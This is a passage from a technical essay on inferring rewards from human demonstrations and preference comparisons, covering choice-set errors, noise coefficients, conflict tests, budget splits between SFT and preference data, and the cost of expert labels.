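| 20, 30 | 2.7 to 1 that she dislikes tilt |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | even odds |
| 0, 10, 20 | 7.4 to 1 that she likes tilt |

In the last row, the learner's set of options includes better ones she didn't have and leaves out the worse ones she rejected. Lowering β_D weakens the wrong conclusion but can't reverse it. If she then answers preference questions, she'll pick the upright cup, and the learner will treat her answers as contradicting her demonstration, even though the two are consistent.

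Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated such errors in grid worlds and found that those like the one in the last row were by far the worst. Their mean regret was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the learner's set included everything the person could do plus a better option she lacked. They suggest assuming a large choice set. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) recommends the opposite, based on a proof that underestimating the choice set is risk-averse and gives better results in the worst case.

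The cup example supports using the smaller set when the controls rule out the best demonstrations. When the learner assumed all five tilts were available, it could draw no conclusion. If it assumes 5 and 15 degrees were available too, the odds become 1.4 to 1 that she likes tilt. The small set works only if every option in it was available to her, as in the second row. A designer can build such a set from trajectories that people have produced with the same controls.

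### A coefficient for each feature and each batch

A single β for a source implies that the person takes equal care over everything. Merker and colleagues drop that assumption in their work on the coffee cup and the laptop. Their model is

P(ξ | ω) ∝ exp(β₁ω₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂ω₂Φ₂(ξ) + …),

with a separate list of coefficients for each batch of demonstrations. The feature that the robot asks about gets a low β in the first batch and a high one in the second, and the other features get the reverse.

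The program judges whether a feature varies unusually widely by comparing its spread with the spread in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator either pursues or ignores it. In simulation, asking about the features found this way generally worked better than asking about random ones.

In Merker and colleagues' study with 12 people, the demonstrations people gave after the robot named a feature raised the normalized reward only with separate coefficients. With uniform coefficients, the same demonstrations lowered it by 0.017. When the researchers also applied separate coefficients to demonstrations that people gave without hearing a feature named, the differences between the types of request were no longer significant. The study therefore supports using separate coefficients more strongly than it supports naming the feature. But the researchers knew which feature the first batch had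 neglected, so the study doesn't show how well the coefficients work when the program has to guess that feature.

The same formula could cover preference answers. The tax company could give its raters a high β for clarity and a low one for legal accuracy, and do the reverse for its experts. Each group's data would then count most where that group is competent. But the coefficients can't be negative, so the formula can describe a driver who pays no attention to speed but not one who regularly drives faster than she would like to be driven. The best option in her case is to ignore what her driving implies about speed.

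### Testing for a conflict

To test whether demonstrations and preferences conflict because of more than noise, a designer can fit a reward to one, use it to predict the other, and check whether it makes more errors than noise alone would cause.

1. Fit a reward to the demonstrations alone.
2. Select preference questions for which this reward clearly favours one option, and set the person's answers aside from training.
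3. Estimate how noisy the answers are without using the demonstrations, for example by repeating some questions later. Someone who picks her favourite 73% of the time gives the same answer twice about 61% of the time, unless she remembers what she said.
4. Compare the number of answers that match the prediction with the number expected at that noise level.

Suppose the customer's driving implies that she wants brisk drives, and the company sets aside 40 questions. If her answers came from the same reward at this noise level, she should pick the brisk drive 29 times, give or take 3.

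If she picks the brisk option 27 times, noise alone can explain the result. If she picks it 20 times, she may be indifferent, she may be answering almost at random, or her driving may be no guide to her taste. If she picks it 10 times, her demonstrations and preferences conflict, because even completely random answers would produce so few brisk choices only about once in 900 tests.

The designer should run the test separately for each important feature, because agreement about distance from other cars can hide a conflict about speed. The designer should also run it in the other direction, using preferences to predict demonstrations, though that requires a plausible set of alternatives the demonstrator could have chosen.

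*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* proposes a related check, which measures how well any reward the robot can represent explains what the person did. Running this check on each source separately and then on both together can help locate the problem. If neither source fits well alone, the reward function may lack a feature that the person cares about. If each fits well alone but no single reward fits both, the more likely cause is a real conflict or a wrong choice set.

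The designer can then show the person a recording of her own demonstration beside the trajectory that ranks highest under the reward fitted to her preferences. If she prefers the other trajectory, her demonstration probably reflects a habit or the limits of the controls. If she prefers her own, the preference data are probably missing something. The recording should be anonymous, because Basu and colleagues' participants tended to prefer the style they believed was their own.

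### Remedies other than a new weight

If the controls cause the mismatch, the designer can improve them or let the person edit a trajectory instead of producing one from scratch. If raters can't see a flaw, the company can show them an expert's notes on each answer or hire raters who would recognise the flaw. These changes improve the feedback itself, so the noise model has less to correct.

A designer who understands the bias can model it. For the car, the learner could assume that preferences follow the weights ω and demonstrations follow ω + δ, where δ is the gap between how people want to be driven and how they drive. But if δ can take any value for each customer, her driving gives no information about ω, because every ω fits it with some δ. Modeling δ helps only if customers or situations share it. Basu and colleagues found that this gap varied between driving tasks, so a single δ for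 all driving would be wrong.

When the two sources reflect different goals, the designer can keep two rewards. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate reward model for each simulated teacher when teachers disagree about how to trade off two objectives. In tests on a simulated running robot, the two teachers' weights ranged from 60–40 and 40–60 to 90–10 and 10–90. For both teachers, the method kept more than 90% of the return achieved by training on their true rewards. These conflicts were between people rather than kinds of feedback, but the same approach could give the car one reward for how its customer drives and another for how she likes to be driven. The company would use the second reward when she is a passenger, and recording more of her own driving would not change that reward.

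## What experiments on labelling budgets found

Before a team weights demonstrations against preferences, it has to decide how many of each to buy. For language models, researchers have directly compared different splits of the same budget by training a model on each mixture and scoring it on a task. These scores don't measure how accurately a reward can be inferred from the data, and the best split of the budget doesn't determine β or a loss coefficient.

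### Five ways to split a budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) did more than 1,000 training runs with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. They used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples for SFT and the rest for preference fine-tuning, mostly with DPO. A written answer and a preference pair each counted as one example. With a budget of 10,000 and a 25% SFT share, the model first imitated 2,500 written answers and then learned from 7,500 pairs.

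All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the main results come from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each run trained a model for one of four tasks:

- summarizing Reddit posts, scored by how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a reference;
- giving helpful answers, scored in the same way;
- following precise instructions, scored by the IFEval benchmark;
- solving school mathematics problems, scored by accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

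Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. As the budget grew, mixtures with more preference data did better. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% SFT did about as well as 20,000 with 75% SFT. The pattern was similar when Raghavendra and colleagues replaced DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad.

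The 1,000-example threshold may partly reflect the training settings. DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's. With 500 pairs, batches of 16 and two passes through the data, DPO makes only about 60 small updates, which may be too few to change the model much. Raghavendra and colleagues report only one learning rate for DPO, so their results can't show whether it had too little data or too little training.

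The fourfold saving should also be interpreted cautiously. On mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone. If extra examples of either kind add little, a small budget can match a large one without an especially good split. On the helpfulness task, the "demonstrations" were the highest-rated responses in existing datasets, so this task doesn't test unselected answers from writers.

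### The cold-start failure in mathematics

Larger budgets favoured preference data, but dropping SFT worked badly. When Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO directly to base models, which have had no fine-tuning, the smaller ones improved little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually got better at summarization and instruction following, but improved only modestly at mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem.

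They then fixed the budget at 10,000 examples and used 10%, 1% or none of it for SFT. In mathematics, 1,000 written solutions followed by 9,000 preference pairs did much better than 10,000 pairs. They report that using less than 10% of the budget for initial SFT improved performance on tests such as GSM8K by 15–20%. The benefit for instruction following was more gradual.

The difficulty was largely with format. A good solution in this dataset has numbered steps and ends with the answer on its own line, but the base model often gives a bare answer even when the prompt asks for steps. One test question asks the price of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels together, which cost $33 and $66. The base model answered $200. After training on 10,000 preference pairs, it wrote numbered lines but ended up repeating the same wrong line. After training on 1,000 written solutions and 9,000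 preference pairs, it reached the right answer, $104.

Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that DPO discourages the new format because it penalizes the model for moving away from its reference, and the base model seldom reasons in steps. Lowering the penalty κ helped slightly. The pairs may also have contributed, because the researchers generated both answers in each pair with a Llama model already trained on 1,000 written solutions. Both answers would therefore often have the right format, so comparing them would teach the base model little about that format.

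The budget leaves out those 1,000 solutions, but the runs with no SFT still depended on them. Without them, the researchers would have needed another source of reasonable answers to compare. A team that starts with no data has to pay for such a source, which strengthens the case for buying some demonstrations first.

### What the labels cost

Counting examples ignores any difference in price between a written answer and a preference pair. Raghavendra and colleagues also give prices per item. They paid the prices in the first row for their mathematics data and took those in the second row from earlier papers.

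| Who produced the label | Written answer | Preference label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |
| Human annotators | $0.50–$1.00 | $0.67 |

At the GPT-4o prices, 5,000 examples with 25% SFT cost $7, and 20,000 with 75% SFT cost $40. For human labels, Raghavendra and colleagues put the price ratio of a written answer to a preference label between 2:1 and 1:1. But the figures in the table give a range from 1.5:1 down to 0.75:1, so a written answer could be cheaper than a preference label. The estimate for written answers comes from a paper about building benchmarks, and may be a poor guide to the price of a long expert answer.

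They next examined how prices affect the best split, using Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and instruction following. The price of a written answer ranged from ten times that of a preference label to a fifth of it. At most price ratios, it was best to buy some SFT data first and then spend more on preferences. Spending heavily on SFT worked better only when the budget was small or written answers were much cheaper than preference labels.

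This recalculation used the same models, so raising the assumed price of a written answer to ten times that of a preference label did not make the answers any better. In practice, paying more may get a more careful writer. At that price, a mixture in which 25% of the examples are written answers spends 77% of its budget on them.

Raghavendra and colleagues ignore the cost of training because it is small compared with the cost of labels, which is reasonable for human labels but less so for synthetic ones. They paid about $1.75 to train on 10,000 examples. That is $0.000175 per example (they state $0.00001), or about a sixth of the price of a synthetic preference label.

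### Buying better pairs instead of more pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that human labels cost between $0.10 and $0.70 per preference pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the work, taking from 10 seconds to 5 minutes over each pair, and some of the authors also labelled pairs without pay. At the top price, an annotator who took five minutes over each pair would earn $8.40 an hour.

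Liu and colleagues trained reward models on preference pairs from public datasets and mainly measured how often these models picked the better answer on standard benchmarks, whereas the budget experiments score the final language model. They found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to their starting data produced almost no improvement, but adding pairs they had checked and filtered kept raising the score.

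The filtering ran in rounds. People labelled some pairs, and language models used those labels as examples when judging other pairs. The table shows average benchmark scores after eight rounds.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Original pairs, uncurated | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, and with labels judged wrong reversed | 83.0 |

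Liu and colleagues also tested how much help annotators needed. They had the same people label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then added each set to data that gave a score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they had notes on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and language models for checking facts and code. The three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so chance could explain the gain of 0.4 but not the gain of 3.2.

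A budget study that counts only pairs misses this difference. A team might gain more by giving its raters better tools than by buying more labels, but Liu and colleagues don't report what each condition cost, so the gain per dollar is unknown.

Some evidence suggests that better reward models also improved the final language model. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, and it averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks with their best reward model, compared with 34.4 with the better of two earlier reward models. The reward models differed in more than curation, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

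They advise spending enough on careful human labels to guide the cheaper automatic ones. In an example with a $50,000 budget, they spend half on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each. The other half is meant to cover 500,000 language-model labels at $0.05 each and several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01 each. But the 500,000 labels alone use up the remaining $25,000, and three million filtered pairs would cost another $30,000. The principle may still be sound, but a team would need to redo the arithmetic before adopting the plan.

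### Finding a split on a small model

Trying several splits on a large model is expensive, so *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether good splits found on small models also work on larger ones. It used the same four tasks and five splits as Raghavendra and colleagues, with Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Budgets went up to 15,000 examples, but the main analysis excludes budgets below 5,000 because their results were unstable.

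The single best split did not always carry over, particularly within the Qwen 2.5 family. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a near-optimal region, which contains every SFT share r that satisfies

score(r) ≥ (1 − ε) × best score.

Here ε is the loss the team will tolerate. If the best split scores 60% on a mathematics test and ε is 10%, every split that scores at least 54% is in the region. The width of the region is the distance between the lowest and highest SFT shares in it. With ε at 10%, the width was between 55% and 75% of the full range on most tasks for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

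A team that can accept a 10% loss thus has a lot of freedom, but that tolerance is generous and applies to the whole score, including what the model could do before training. On the helpfulness task, Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before training and about 2.3 after training with larger budgets. A split that scored 2.07 would be within 10% of the best while achieving less than a quarter of the available improvement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wide region in this case may mean only that no split helped much.

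The region generally widened as models grew, partly because larger models score higher, which makes 10% of the best score a larger margin. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed margin based on the smallest model's score, the region for Llama on mathematics narrowed as model size increased. The widening is therefore not good evidence that larger models are less sensitive to the split.

For choosing a split in practice, they recommend three steps:

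1. Train the smallest model in the family with all five splits, at the budget intended for the large model.
2. Find the splits that score within 5% or 10% of the best one.
3. Use the midpoint between the lowest and highest of these SFT shares for the large model.

In tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the recommended split was near-optimal for the larger model in 94.3% of cases at a 5% tolerance and 97.1% at 10%. In a separate comparison on three combinations of task and model family, splits taken from the small model were near-optimal 90–95% of the time at a 5% tolerance, while always choosing 50% SFT was near-optimal only 20–60% of the time. At a 10% tolerance, the ranges were 95–100% and 70–100%. The comparison doesn't include a fixed share of 25% SFT, which would be a stronger baseline given the earlier results.

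The procedure saves computing time but not labels. Training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model with all five splits takes about as long as training the 8-billion-parameter model once. But testing both SFT alone and preferences alone at a budget of 10,000 requires 10,000 written answers and 10,000 preference pairs, twice as many items as the final model will use. The procedure therefore suits a team that already has plenty of similar data or can generate it cheaply. A team that pays people for every label would have to spend twice its budget to choose a split. Testing at a smaller budget is not a safe substitute, because the best split depends on the budget and the results are less stable.

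### What happens as written answers become dearer

Wang and colleagues also divided a monetary budget instead of a number of examples. They set the price of a written answer at 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the price of a preference pair and repeated the analysis for mathematics and summarization. The range of near-optimal splits generally widened as written answers became more expensive, and they conclude that the split matters less when SFT is expensive.

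This is likely because, when a written answer costs much more than a preference pair, very different splits of the budget still yield mostly preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of items that would be written answers.

| Price of a written answer relative to a pair | 25% of money on SFT | 50% of money on SFT | 75% of money on SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 40% | 67% | 86% |
| 1:1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
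| 5:1 | 6% | 17% | 38% |
| 10:1 | 3% | 9% | 23% |

At 10:1, all three splits of the budget give a small amount of SFT data followed by many pairs, the kind of mixture that worked well for Raghavendra and colleagues. At 1:2, the same splits give much more SFT data. Wang and colleagues also tested 1:2 on mathematics, because DPO takes two to three times as much compute time per example as SFT. As expected from this explanation, the region was much narrower, and it shrank to a single split for the smallest model.

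Even with the wider region, expensive written answers may lower the best score, because the money buys less. The region only compares each split with the best one at the same prices. If a pair costs $0.001, then $10 divided equally between pairs and written answers buys 10,000 items when an answer costs the same as a pair, but only 5,500 when it costs ten times as much.

### Offline training and cheap labels

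Most of the budget experiments use offline methods such as DPO, which train on pairs collected in advance. Developers who use RLHF can instead ask raters to compare the current model's answers, so that new labels target its latest mistakes. That could make preference data more useful than it was in these experiments. Wang and colleagues tested one online method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and found broadly similar regions with somewhat more variation. But in GRPO the model learns from automatic scores for its answers, so these results don't show how many human comparisons a team should buy.

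Much of the data was also synthetic. For mathematics, GPT-4o both wrote the demonstrations and scored the answers used to make preference pairs, and Wang and colleagues reused those datasets. Demonstrations and preferences from the same model probably agree more than a tax expert's answers and an untrained rater's choices would. The experiments therefore provide little information about how to divide a budget when the two conflict.

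None of the three studies used a panel of professionals or measured how long the same expert takes to write an answer and how long to compare two. Liu and colleagues discarded pairs when annotators could not tell which answer was better. They regarded language models with search tools as the only practical option, short of paying experts, for questions beyond the annotators' knowledge. Professionals' pay could limit a team to a few hundred labels. Raghavendra and colleagues found that SFT alone did best with budgets that small, but Wang and colleagues found the ranking of splits too unstable to include in their main analysis.

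## Choosing weights and questions when professionals are paid by the hour

A company that hires tax lawyers or nurses to teach its system may be able to afford only a few hundred labels. It has to decide which item of feedback to buy next and how much weight to give each item it receives. The price of an expert's time should affect which feedback the company buys, but not how much weight that feedback gets.

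### What an expert's time costs

For *GDPval*, a benchmark for language models, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked lawyers, nurses, engineers and other professionals, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn their real work into tasks and supply a finished piece of work for each. On 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professionals' work with language models' output, both unlabelled.

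| | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a piece of work | 404 minutes | $361 |
| Assessing a piece of work | 109 minutes | $86 |

Producing a piece of work corresponds to giving a demonstration, and assessing one corresponds to answering a preference question, so a demonstration costs about 4.2 times as much as a preference answer. The dollar figures multiply the time by the median wage in each occupation, and Patwardhan and colleagues say this wage probably understates what such experienced people charge. The experts estimated the production times themselves, while software recorded the assessment times. A separate summary of the same 220 tasks gives a mean production time of 9.5 hours, a median of 5 and a maximum of 100. Because the times vary so much, a company should time its own tasks rather than use the average.

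The 109 minutes cover an expert's first assessment of a task, which includes reading the request and any attached files. Comparing a second pair of answers to the same request should take her less time, so a company can probably lower the average cost of a comparison by having the same expert compare several pairs for each request.

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If they share the same taste, never declare a tie and make independent mistakes, and each picks the better option with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 71% when p is 82%, so β_P times the difference in reward would be about 1.5 on an average pair. If the experts' tastes differ, each picks the better option by her own taste more than 82% of the time.

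An expert's work is not always the best answer available. Graders rated 47.6% of the pieces by Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the test, as good as or better than the professional's. A program that automatically labelled the professional's work as better would have disagreed with the graders in nearly half of these comparisons. The share is probably higher for the stronger models of 2026.

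This suggests a cheaper way to obtain demonstrations. An expert can assess a model's draft and do the work herself only if the draft isn't good enough. If a fraction w of drafts pass, the expected cost of her time is

$86 + (1 − w) × $361.

GPT-5 had a w of 39%, which gives a cost of $306, or 15% less than starting from scratch. GPT-4o had a w of 12.5%, which gives $402, more than starting from scratch. Using drafts saves money when more than about 24% of them pass.

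An expert who accepts a draft has chosen it over several more hours of work. Her acceptance shows only that fixing the draft's faults is not worth that much time to her. She might have written something different herself, so the learner should not treat an accepted draft as an ordinary demonstration.

### Effort that the invoice leaves out

Demonstrations can also be physically tiring. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared 12 people who answered preference questions about a robot arm with 12 people from an earlier study who had guided an arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire with scores up to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for preference questions and 31.7 for hands-on demonstrations (p = 0.002).

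The difference in overall workload was much smaller, at 17.4 against 24.2, and could be due to chance (p = 0.205). Without the physical item, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. A surgeon who teaches a robot arm may therefore find comparisons much less tiring, but nothing in the study suggests that a lawyer at a desk would too. The two groups were also small and consisted of different people.

### Why a costly item doesn't earn a larger β

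Suppose the driver with 12 routes, four of which could be her favourite, moves oversized loads for a living. Recording one of her runs costs $150, and asking her to compare two routes costs $20. Her favourite is worth g more than any other route, and βg is 4 for both kinds of feedback.

Multiplying a demonstration's coefficient by 7.5 because it costs 7.5 times as much as a comparison can reverse the learner's conclusion. Suppose the driver demonstrates route 1 and later picks route 2 over route 1 on two separate occasions. With the correct coefficients, the log-odds for route 1 over route 2 are 4 − 8 = −4, a probability of about 2%. With β_D g raised to 30, the log-odds are +22, and the learner is almost certain that she prefers route 1. She would have to pick route 2 eight times in total to change its conclusion.

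If the driver doubles her fee, her answers will be no more accurate, so the posterior should not change. Higher pay can raise β indirectly if it attracts more careful people or gives them time to check their work. The estimated β will already include that effect, so the designer has no reason to adjust separately for pay.

Noise, by contrast, affects both what to buy and how much it counts.

### Bits per dollar

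A simple way to choose the next purchase is to divide each option's expected information gain by its price and pick the option with the highest ratio. The gains below come from the 12-route example.

| Item | Information gain | Price | Bits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, βg = 4 | 1.424 bits | $150 | 0.0095 |
| Comparison, βg = 4 | 0.435 bits | $20 | 0.022 |
| Comparison, βg = 1 | 0.080 bits | $20 | 0.0040 |

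If the driver is equally reliable at demonstrating and comparing routes, comparisons give more than twice as much information per dollar as demonstrations. If she compares routes carelessly, so that βg is 1 for comparisons but still 4 for demonstrations, demonstrations give more than twice as much per dollar as comparisons. Better questions would not change that, because even a question about the only two routes that could still be her favourite yields at most 0.16 bits at βg = 1, or 0.0080 bits per dollar.

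With βg = 4 for both, a demonstration is the better buy only if it costs less than about 3.3 times as much as a comparison. The ratio in GDPval is 4.2, so comparisons would still be the better buy, but narrowly. These calculations all apply to the first purchase, and the company should recalculate after each one because the gains change as the learner's belief changes.

Robotics researchers have built learners that make this kind of choice. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) describes one that selects both the question and the kind of feedback, and lets the designer set a cost for each kind of feedback.

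### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost instead of dividing by it. Their robot asks the question with the highest value of

information gain − cost,

and stops when even the best question has a negative value. They present a theorem that this is the best time to stop. The proof runs as follows:

1. The total gain from a series of questions is the sum of what each one adds to the answers before it.
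2. By submodularity, a question adds no more after other answers than it would if the robot asked it now.
3. Each question in the series is therefore worth no more than the best question available now. If that value is negative, so is the total for any series.

Conversely, if the best question has a value of zero or more, asking it doesn't lower the expected total, so the robot has no reason to stop.

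As with the theorem on order, submodularity doesn't cover questions that the robot chooses based on earlier answers. The 12-route example shows that the stopping theorem can fail for such questions. Suppose the company asks the driver to compare routes 1 and 2, then routes 3 and 4, and finally the two routes she picked.

| Purchase | Price | Information gain | Chance of then choosing her favourite |
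|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 0 bits | 25% |
| One comparison | $20 | 0.435 bits | 49% |
| Two comparisons | $40 | 0.870 bits | 49% |
| Three comparisons | $60 | 1.724 bits | 96% |
| One demonstration | $150 | 1.424 bits | 86% |

The third comparison is worth almost twice as much as the first because the company can use the earlier answers to choose which two routes to compare. If a bit is worth $45 to the company, the first comparison is worth $19.58 and costs $20. No other single comparison is worth more, so a company following the rule would stop before asking anything. But the three comparisons together are worth about $78 and cost $60. A company should therefore check whether a short series of questions would be worth its price before it stops.

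Subtracting the cost can also lead to the wrong purchase. If a bit is worth $200, the demonstration has a net value of $135 and the first comparison has a net value of $67, so this rule selects the demonstration. But three comparisons would provide more information for $90 less. Bits per dollar is a better basis for choosing the next item when the price of one item could buy several cheaper ones.

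### An exchange rate between bits and money

The company needs to know how many dollars a bit is worth before it can subtract dollars from bits. If it intends to spend its whole budget, it can rank questions by bits per dollar instead, because the exchange rate doesn't affect that ranking. It still needs a rate to decide whether to leave some of the money unspent.

Bıyık and colleagues set their cost by simulation. For each of 100 simulated users, they found the point at which the learned reward had almost stopped improving, and recorded the cost that would have made the robot stop there. They then applied the average cost to 100 new simulated users. On all four tasks, the robot stopped where the total gain minus cost was nearly optimal. But finding the point where improvement ends requires the true reward, which a company doesn't have for its real experts. The test shows that the stopping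 rule works when someone has already chosen a sensible cost.

A company can instead value feedback by how much it improves decisions. Suppose that choosing the driver's favourite route saves $100 compared with any other. The three comparisons cost $60 and raise the chance of choosing it from 25% to 96%, which is worth $71. The demonstration costs $150 and raises the chance to 86%, which is worth $61. This method needs no price per bit, but it makes looking ahead even more important, because the second comparison doesn't improve the decision on its own but makes the third more useful.

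Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, use this approach for a robot that sorts objects alongside a person. The robot can ask her to teach it a skill by demonstration, ask how she wants an object handled, or leave the object to her. It asks about her preferences only if

price of the question + expected cost of the best plan after her answer ≤ cost of the current plan.

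An answer that wouldn't change the plan has no value, however much information it contains. In one simulation, the person's effort counted as 80 points when she did a task herself, 20 when she answered a question, and 50, 100 or 200 when she taught the robot a skill. Each task the robot did added 10 points. If the teaching succeeds and the robot also has to ask her preference, teaching a 100-point skill is worthwhile when the robot will use it at least twice. A 200-point skill has to be used at least four times.

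The table gives the total cost of 15 tasks, averaged over 30 simulated sequences, for this planner and for a learner that chose its requests by information gain.

| Cost of teaching a skill | Planner | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 631 | 631 |
| 100 | 840 | 974 |
| 200 | 1,158 | 1,310 |

When the cost of teaching was low, the two learners did equally well. When it was 100, the information-gain learner still asked the person to teach it every skill, including those it would use only once. A tax company would make the same mistake if it paid a lawyer to write a model answer to a question that two customers a year will ask. It would do better to have her answer those customers herself.

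The planner only works if the tasks are known in advance, and the simulation uses invented costs. Vats and colleagues also assume that one answer settles the person's preference about a task, so their results don't show how to allow for noisy answers.

Information gain can also pick poor questions when the reward has many features. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) simulated a human and a robot. To predict 90% of preferences correctly, the learner needed about 958 questions when they were chosen at random, 563 when they were chosen by information gain, and 413 with a rule that favours questions near the boundary between what the person would accept and reject in a comparison. At $86 a question, using the boundary rule instead of random choice would save about $47,000. But with the largest number of features tested, information gain needed more questions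 than random choice. According to the paper, information gain can favour regions where the learner has little data and its candidate rewards disagree only because they extrapolate differently.

### What it is worth paying to measure the noise

Measuring reliability also takes expert time. Ghosal and colleagues collected 20 calibration responses for each kind of feedback. At the driver's prices, 20 comparisons cost $400 and 20 demonstrations cost $3,000. At the GDPval averages, they cost $1,720 and $7,220.

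Whether calibration is worth the money depends on the size of the budget. Suppose the company knows βg is 4 for the driver's demonstrations but thinks βg is equally likely to be 4 or 1 for her comparisons. Without calibration, it should buy comparisons, which yield 0.0129 bits per dollar on average. If it knew the value for comparisons, it would buy comparisons when that value was 4 and demonstrations when it was 1, for an average of 0.0156 bits per dollar. Knowing the value is therefore worth up to about 18% of the budget. Twenty comparisons, which cost $400, would usually be enough to tell the two values apart, so buying them for calibration makes sense if the budget is more than about $2,300.

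This calculation assumes that later items yield as much information as the first, which is roughly true if the company has many separate topics to ask about. It also assumes that the calibration responses reveal nothing about the real reward. Estimating β from ordinary feedback, where possible, avoids paying for separate calibration responses.

In professional work, unlike in matters of a driver's taste, it is sometimes known which of two answers deserves the higher reward. The tax company can insert a legal error into a copy of a correct answer and ask a lawyer to compare the two. Her success rate measures how reliably she notices errors of that kind, but not how reliably she judges clarity or tone.

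Demonstrations are too expensive to calibrate in the same way, but comparisons can help. The company can show a lawyer her own earlier answer beside several alternatives, without saying who wrote each one, and record how often she prefers hers. If she often prefers another answer, β_D should be low. Each comparison costs $20, while a new demonstration costs $150.

### Specialists and cheaper judges

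Giving each expert a separate β for each feature also affects which expert to ask. Suppose the tax company employs lawyers and accountants. On legal accuracy, a lawyer has a β of 2 and an accountant 0.2, and on arithmetic the values are reversed. Two answers differ only in legal accuracy, by a reward of 1. A lawyer picks the better one 88% of the time and an accountant 55% of the time. If both answers are equally likely to be the better one, the lawyer's choice provides 0.47 bits of information and the accountant's 0.007. The lawyer therefore provides more information per dollar unless she charges at least about 66 times as much.

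The same coefficients determine how to combine their answers. Suppose one lawyer (β = 2) prefers answer A and three accountants (β = 0.2 each) prefer answer B. The log-odds for A are 2 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4, a probability of 80%. A learner that gives everybody a β of 1 would calculate 1 − 3 = −2 and give A a probability of 12%.

*Asking Smarter Questions* applies a similar idea to demonstrations and preferences from one person. Its learner uses the demonstrations only to learn about the features the person attended to, and uses preference questions to learn about the ones she neglected. A language model also identifies features that probably don't matter, and the learner starts with their weights near zero. In simulation, the average reward was 13.0% higher than with the usual prior after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. In the study with 12 people, both this prior and an explanation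 of which feature to consider significantly improved the learned reward. However, the researchers gave the learner the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show what happens when that list is wrong.

For the tax company, this would mean learning legal accuracy from the lawyers' written answers and clarity from customers' comparisons. But feedback on each feature separately cannot show how much clarity is worth giving up for a more precise legal statement. In simulations by Merker and colleagues, when one feature had been neglected and every question focused on it alone, the results improved at first and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others. The company therefore needs some comparisons in which the more legally accurate answer is the less clear one. It also has to decide whose view of that trade-off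 should count, which neither specialist's β can determine.

Automatic graders can take over some of the comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to imitate the expert graders. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. On the same assumptions as before, the automatic grader picks the better piece of work about 75% of the time and an expert 82%. If each piece is equally likely to be better, the automatic grader's choice gives 0.18 bits of information and the expert's gives 0.33. Two independent automatic graders this accurate would together give about as much information as one expert, for a small fraction of $86.

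Running the same grader twice doesn't give two independent judgments, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts. A company could let the grader screen most pairs and reserve the experts for those where the learner is uncertain. It should also have experts judge a random sample of the screened pairs. The difficult pairs alone would make the grader look less reliable than it is, and only a representative sample can show which features it misjudges.

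### A procedure for a small budget

The steps below apply these points to the tax company, which pays $150 for a written answer and $20 for a comparison. None of the studies discussed here tested the whole sequence with paid professionals, and some steps have stronger evidence than others.

1. **Buy a small pilot of both kinds.** Ten written answers and 40 comparisons cost $2,300. They should cover some of the same topics, so that the learner can separate noise from indifference. The pairs should also resemble those the company expects to buy later. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) argues that people answer unreliably when two options are nearly identical and also when they have almost nothing in common, whereas the Boltzmann model allows only for the first problem. A β from comparisons of two inheritance-tax answers may be too high for a comparison between inheritance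 tax and VAT. The size of the pilot is a guess.

2. **Repeat some items.** Asking the same experts to judge the 40 pairs again a few weeks later costs $800. If they give the same answer 71% of the time, β_P times the typical reward difference is probably between about 1.2 and 1.9, a range of one standard error either way. Having a second expert judge the pairs as well helps to distinguish carelessness from a difference in taste. Repetition can't detect an error that an expert makes every time.

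3. **Fit the coefficients and lean towards low values.** The company should lower β_D and β_P by the same factor. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations support leaning low for one kind of feedback at a time, and their study with seven people supports fitting β. There is no comparable test with professionals.

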